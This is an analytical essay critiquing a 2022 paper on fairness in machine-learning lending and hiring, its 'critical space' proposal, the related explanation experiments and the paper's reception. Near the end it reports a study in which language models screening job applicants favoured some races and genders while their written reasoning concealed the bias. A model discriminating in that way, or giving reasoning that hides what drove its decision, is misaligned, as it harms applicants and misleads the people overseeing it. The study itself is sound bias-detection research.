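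Their audit is also limited, because they had to estimate race and gender, mainly from names, and they tested loan prices but not refusals. Still, they found group disparities in a model that used detailed data but no group labels, and they needed group labels to find and correct those disparities.

### The charge of complex domination

John-Mathews, Cardon and Balagué accept that detailed data may capture things that categories miss, but they object to its effect on criticism. Boltanski distinguishes two ways those who run society's tests can respond to critics. Under *simple domination*, they defend the existing tests and repair the faults that critics point out. Under *complex domination*, they keep changing the tests, which leaves critics no stable rule to criticise, and justify the changes by appealing to expert knowledge of how the world is.

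According to the 2022 paper, machine learning with behavioural traces produces complex domination in three steps. First, data without recognisable categories leave no hypothesis space, so nobody can check whether the model assesses people on the right qualities. Second, only experts can work with the data, and they keep adding variables and changing the test. Third, the people affected can no longer understand the decision well enough to object. John-Mathews, Cardon and Balagué fear a divided society in which some people cannot criticise the rules while others know how to get round them.

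"From Reality to World" illustrates the first step with a study that does not fit it well. It says that Lu and colleagues needed no hypothesis about the causes of default. But Lu and colleagues chose variables that people can name, such as the number of cities a borrower had visited, rather than feeding a raw stream of calls and purchases into their model. They often had a reason for the choice. For example, they singled out purchases of games because they saw these as a sign of self-indulgence. They then ranked the variables by importance, and found that the use of game apps and spending on game cards came just behind the income of the borrower's city. People can argue about whether a lender should judge them by such things. The paper's criticism is stronger against systems that learn directly from video or text, where no one has named the variables in advance.

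The American audit also confirms that an auditor can detect unfairness without a hypothesis space. Coots and colleagues could have run their profit test without knowing the model's variables, although they did need the variables to look for the cause of the unfairness.

The 2022 paper has little evidence for the second step. Showing that experts keep changing the test in response to criticism would require following a lender over several years and recording what it changed and why. None of these studies does that. Profit also explains the move to detailed data at least as well as criticism does. Phone data raised the Chinese company's best achievable profit by about 15%, and Coots and colleagues attribute the growth of algorithmic lending in the United States largely to the financial benefits of better prediction. The older tests were not always open to criticism either. Before the experiment,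 the Chinese company's staff decided on applications by hand, using their own experience and facts such as age, income and education.

On the third step, John-Mathews, Cardon and Balagué cite a survey as evidence that people affected by algorithms struggle to understand fairness. In *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020) explained fairness rules to members of the US public and then tested them with nine questions. In the first survey, 147 people answered questions about demographic parity and got an average of 6.2 right. In the second, 349 people each saw one of four rules: demographic parity, equalised odds or one of two versions of equal opportunity. The average score was 53% after the researchers removed questions that worked badly, which is poor given that seven of the original nine questions had only two possible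 answers.

People with a university degree did better. The hardest rule was the version of equal opportunity concerning qualified applicants who do not get an offer. The 2022 paper adds that people who agree with a fairness rule are unlikely to understand it. In the first survey, those who agreed with the rule did score lower than those who disagreed (5.5 against 7.0), but the relationship was very weak in the second.

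All the rules in the survey are group metrics, and Saha and colleagues presented them as rules for a human decision-maker, such as a hiring manager. The results provide no evidence about behavioural data. If anything, they count against the first position, because they suggest that many people could not use the standard metrics to make a complaint, even when the categories are as familiar as men and women. Experts may therefore dominate the argument about fairness whichever kind of data a lender uses.

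The third part of the charge, the third step, still holds up best, though more because of access to the data than because of its format. The women in the American audit could not have known that they were probably paying too much, because each saw only her own interest rate. Researchers needed tens of thousands of loan records, supplied by the platform, to find the pattern. John-Mathews and Cardon's point about comparison applies here.

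Comparing groups would also miss some complaints, as with Retorio's bookshelf. An applicant rejected for spending money on games might think her games were none of the lender's business, but she could object only if she knew they had counted against her.

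## The authors' proposal and its reception

John-Mathews, Cardon and Balagué propose a *critical space* in which many parties would agree on new categories for judging a model, but they do not want employers and lenders to go back to using only categories. The critical space would connect the qualities that designers have in mind (the hypothesis space) with what the model has learned (the statistical space).

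Their example is a hiring program that uses videos of job interviews and records of what applicants buy. It predicts who will have the best evaluations two years after joining the company. The authors describe four steps:

1. The participants break down the goal. They ask what a "good" candidate is, who decides that, and whether it means someone hard-working, pleasant or competent. The answers tell them what to investigate.
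2. They experiment on the model. For instance, they alter a candidate's purchases and watch whether the decision changes. Each trial shows how the model behaves around one case.
3. They repeat the trials, using visualisation tools, until stable patterns appear. Suppose the program selects too many people who smile in the interview, and smiling candidates who also buy impulsively turn out to be bad employees. "Candidates who smile but buy impulsively" then becomes a new category.
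4. They debate whether an employer may base decisions on that category. They also survey people in the training data to find out who belongs to it in ordinary social terms, such as age or sex.

### What the hiring example leaves out

Altering the inputs shows what the program would decide, but not how anyone would perform at work. To learn that smiling impulsive buyers make bad employees, the company needs later evaluations of people it hired. Suppose it hired 100 smiling candidates, 20 of them impulsive buyers, and 30 of the 100 did badly. If 14 of those 30 were impulsive buyers, the failure rate is 70% in the new category of smiling impulsive buyers and 20% among the other 80. The company cannot do this calculation for people it rejected, and the managers who evaluate the employees may have prejudices of their own.

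A search through many combinations will also turn up patterns that arise by chance. Fifty behavioural signals form 1,225 pairs, and a test with a 5% false alarm rate would flag about 61 of them even if none were related to performance. The participants would have to check each new category on employees whose records they had not used to find it. The paper does not mention such a check.

The example is also more about accuracy than fairness. The program overrates smiling impulsive buyers, so the employer would benefit from rejecting more of them. The people with a grievance are those who lost a place because they did not smile. Some of them might have facial paralysis or depression, and a lawyer could treat their rejection as disability discrimination. The participants begin by discussing the employer's goal, but they do not ask at any of the four steps whether an employer should look at applicants'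 shopping at all.

### Who takes part and who is responsible

The authors want as many people as possible to take part, and they mention end users, data scientists, ethicists and AI product managers. The end users of hiring software are usually recruiters. The list doesn't include rejected applicants, but it is open-ended and the authors probably wouldn't exclude them.

Experts would keep a good deal of control, because they build the tools and decide which inputs a participant can alter. Someone who can change only the purchases, for example, won't discover the effects of other inputs. The authors hope that widely understandable visualisations will help, but letting outsiders design their own tests would probably help more. The journalists who added a bookshelf to a candidate's video ran such a test without seeing inside the model.

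The authors call their proposal a model of shared responsibility. They reason that nobody can hold designers responsible for a program's output without a stable account of what caused it. Companies would review designers' decisions against a charter of principles, perhaps with external auditors and ethics committees. But the authors leave the practical arrangements to future research, and do not say who decides when participants disagree or what happens if the company ignores them. This is a serious gap, since they argue earlier that companies will rarely correct unfairness without a binding mechanism.

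### Explanations that reduce complaints

John-Mathews had already run experiments that bear on the proposal, because they tested how well ordinary people can criticise a model when someone explains it to them. For *Some Critical and Ethical Perspectives on the Empirical Turn of AI Interpretability* (2021), he asked 800 members of a consumer panel to imagine that a bank's program had refused them a €1,500 loan. For half of them the program took gender into account, and they were to imagine themselves as a woman whom it would have accepted had she been a man. Participants saw one of the following:

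- no explanation;
- a table of points for each fact about the applicant;
- a chart of how much each fact had counted, based on a method called Shapley values;
- two "what if" statements, saying which loan amount or duration would have led to approval.

| Reaction to the sexist decision | No explanation | Points table | Importance chart | What-if statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made a negative comment | 55% | 51% | 55% | 38% |
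| Wanted to contest the decision | 58% | 55% | 66% | 37% |

People who saw the what-if statements complained less than people who saw no explanation, although only the difference in comments was statistically significant. They were also about as likely to make negative comments when the program ignored gender (39%) as when it didn't. John-Mathews concludes that a company that chooses explanations by how well customers receive them will tend to choose ones that hide injustice, even if it doesn't intend to.

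The conclusion is plausible, but he had limited the what-if statements to things an applicant can change, so they could not mention gender. "You would have got the loan if you were a man" is also a what-if statement, and it would have exposed the sexism immediately. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effect of who chooses the statements than about the format. This matters for the critical space because its second step consists entirely of what-if tests.

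The results for the points table are less reliable. In the sexist version printed in the preprint's appendix, the applicant's points add up to 243, above the 210 needed for approval. But the explanation gives a total of 201, which leaves out gender and matches the table for the other version, so a careful reader might have complained about the arithmetic. The sexist table also gives men only two extra points.

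Education made a large difference. Among people who saw the table or the chart, 78% of those with higher education wanted to contest the sexist decision, compared with 47% when the program ignored gender. Among those without higher education, the figures were 36% and 32%. Less educated people also made criticisms, but they more often rejected the whole procedure, for example by saying that a bank's decision should be more humane. Such objections made up 43% of their criticisms and 17% of those from the more educated. These objections resemble what the 2022 paper calls radical criticism, and they could easily be overlooked in a critical space equipped with charts and simulations.

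John-Mathews also asked people to predict what the program would do in other cases. *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021) covers 400 people in France, who appear to be half of the larger study's sample. They answered two questions about how the decision would change if the applicant owned different property or had more past loans. On average, people with no explanation got 0.78 right, those with the points table 1.22, and those with the what-if statements 0.56. John-Mathews suggests that the statements drew attention away from everything they left out. The importance chart made people feel better able to improve their application but barely raised their score when he tested them on it.

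He recommends simple models wherever they work well enough. On the German credit data, his points system ranked applicants about as well as a neural network. A lender with a similar result could publish the points table and would have much less need for a critical space. The proposal makes more sense for video and other data that simple models handle badly.

### When is a new category just?

The authors deliberately set criteria only for the process that forms the new categories and do not specify the "right properties" for the categories themselves. This is reasonable because nobody can list in advance every trait that a model might pick up. But an open debate can still produce an unjust result, particularly if recruiters and engineers outnumber the people they judge.

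The survey in the fourth step brings the old categories back, as the authors openly intend, by giving the new category a "realist" description after the fact. If most smiling impulsive buyers turned out to be young women, the participants could turn to existing discrimination law. If no familiar group stood out, they would need some other standard, such as whether the trait matters for the job, whether people can change it, or, following Green, whether acting on it would reinforce a social hierarchy. The paper does not choose among such standards.

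The old categories are still useful in this new role. Starting from the model's behaviour and then asking whom it affects can reveal a problem, such as a preference for smiling, that a standard audit would miss. But surveying people in the training data would leave out rejected applicants if the data covers only employees, and asking about health or ethnic origin would mean collecting sensitive information that EU law restricts.

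The new categories may also be too short-lived to support a complaint. Once the employer retrains its model, the model may no longer treat smiling impulsive buyers differently, and another employer's model may never have done so. By contrast, a woman can compare her treatment with that of men at any company. John-Mathews and Cardon themselves regard such comparisons as essential to showing that a result is unfair. According to Institut Louis Bachelier, John-Mathews's thesis ends by proposing an "open and material enquiry" that constantly updates the question of ends and means. This is uncomfortably close to complex domination, in which those in power keep changing the tests. To differ from it, a critical space would have to give other people a say in the changes and keep its categories fixed long enough for someone to use them.

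John-Mathews, Cardon and Balagué concede part of this. They write that if general ethical principles are too vague, a pragmatic approach "might be too flexible". They also admit that the proposal assumes computer scientists will succeed in building tools to explore what models have learned. They considered the existing methods promising but experimental, and so complex that an ethical examination was difficult.

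### Tools and later studies

Researchers have since become better at finding bias inside models. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025) had language models screen job applicants. When they added realistic details, such as a company's name and a demanding hiring standard, the models favoured black and female candidates, with gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates. The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks then identified patterns of internal activity that correspond to race and gender and neutralised them, which usually reduced the gaps to below 1 percentage point.

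The work shows that the inside of a model is more accessible than John-Mathews, Cardon and Balagué feared in 2022. But Karvonen and Marks knew what they were looking for and used examples labelled by race and gender to find it. Their method corrects bias between known groups and does not discover groups like the smiling impulsive buyers. A method that searched without labels would still need someone to work out what each pattern meant and whether acting on it was unfair.

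The authors said in 2022 that they were building the AI Autopsy Platform, a tool to dissect and diagnose AI systems after ethical incidents. It is unclear what became of it. John-Mathews also co-founded Giskard, a French company that makes software for testing AI models, including language models.

He also took part in an interview study with data scientists, *Re-enacting machine learning practices to enquire into the moral issues they pose* (2023), which resembles parts of the critical space. The researchers asked participants to recall how they had built and chosen their algorithms, then gave them tools that score an algorithm's "ethicality" and confronted them with objections from invented characters based on people in their working environment. The researchers wanted to study how data scientists handle moral problems during technical work and to encourage them to question that work. Staged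 objections are a practical way to prompt reflection, but an invented critic can raise only objections the researchers have thought of, and cannot refuse a compromise.

### How scholars have used the paper

Detailed replies to the proposal are hard to find. Articles that cite "From Reality to World" cover subjects including responsible language processing, AI in marketing, trust in chatbots and the consumption of violent entertainment. Most appeared in business and management journals. The range of subjects suggests that the paper has readers outside the study of fair algorithms, but a citation does not mean that a writer has adopted or tested the critical space.

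In *L'équité dans la machine* (2022), published in the French Statistical Society's journal *Statistique et Société*, the sociologist Bilel Benbouzid places the paper within a wider history in which arguments over fairness metrics led researchers to rely more and more on interpretation. Because group metrics can miss unfairness within groups, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012 that a model should treat similar individuals similarly. That requires a measure of similarity, and choosing one is a political decision. Matt Kusner and colleagues then proposed asking whether a person would have received the same decision if they had belonged to a different group.

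Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann objected that one cannot change a person's race or sex while leaving the rest of their life unchanged. They wanted researchers to map the social relations that make up these categories. The same objection applies to the second step of the critical space. Participants can change "man" to "woman" in a record, but the record's career and purchases remain those of a man.

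Benbouzid says John-Mathews, Cardon and Balagué go further in treating categories as conventions, meaning agreements among people rather than facts about them. He adds that such proposals are still little noticed ("encore peu visibles"). He mentions their proposal favourably but briefly, as a sign that the debate could move towards a more plural view of society, and does not examine its four steps.

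Benbouzid's account seems to contradict this one, because he says that fairness researchers are turning away from realism, while "From Reality to World" calls the same researchers realists. Much of the disagreement comes from using the word differently. Benbouzid uses "realism" for the belief that a statistic simply measures something that exists independently of the people measuring it. A researcher can reject that belief and still use race and gender, which is enough to make her a realist in the 2022 paper's sense.

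Benbouzid thinks the field is moving towards a model of objectivity in which experts exercise judgement and openly defend a partial point of view, whereas John-Mathews, Cardon and Balagué want to reduce the power of experts by bringing in other people. Benbouzid also reports a legal proposal by Sandra Wachter and colleagues that is clearer about who decides. Under it, systems would produce statistical evidence and early warnings of discrimination, and courts would judge what is unfair. A critical space could supply such evidence, and a court could give the space's findings the force they otherwise lack.

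Cardon and John-Mathews, two of the paper's three authors, develop its argument most substantially in *The displacement of reality tests* (2023), which distinguishes several ways of selecting people. In a "form test", fixed criteria decide the outcome, as when single mothers get priority for a nursery place. In a "continuous test", machine learning uses an ever-growing stream of data to predict how someone will behave. A footnote citing the 2022 paper says that bias metrics and similar measures can translate a machine's test back into a form test, which people can then criticise. This supports the view that the critical space depends on restoring categories.

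Cardon and John-Mathews are also more cautious about how far the change has gone. They write that continuous tests have spread quickly in online recommendations and advertising but have not yet reached far into recruitment, policing, courts, medicine or education. They also reconsider the claim that the hypothesis space has disappeared, which they say amounts to telling social scientists to give up on understanding these systems. They would rather see social scientists study closely how neural networks calculate, and leave open whether the new tests are only a form of domination.
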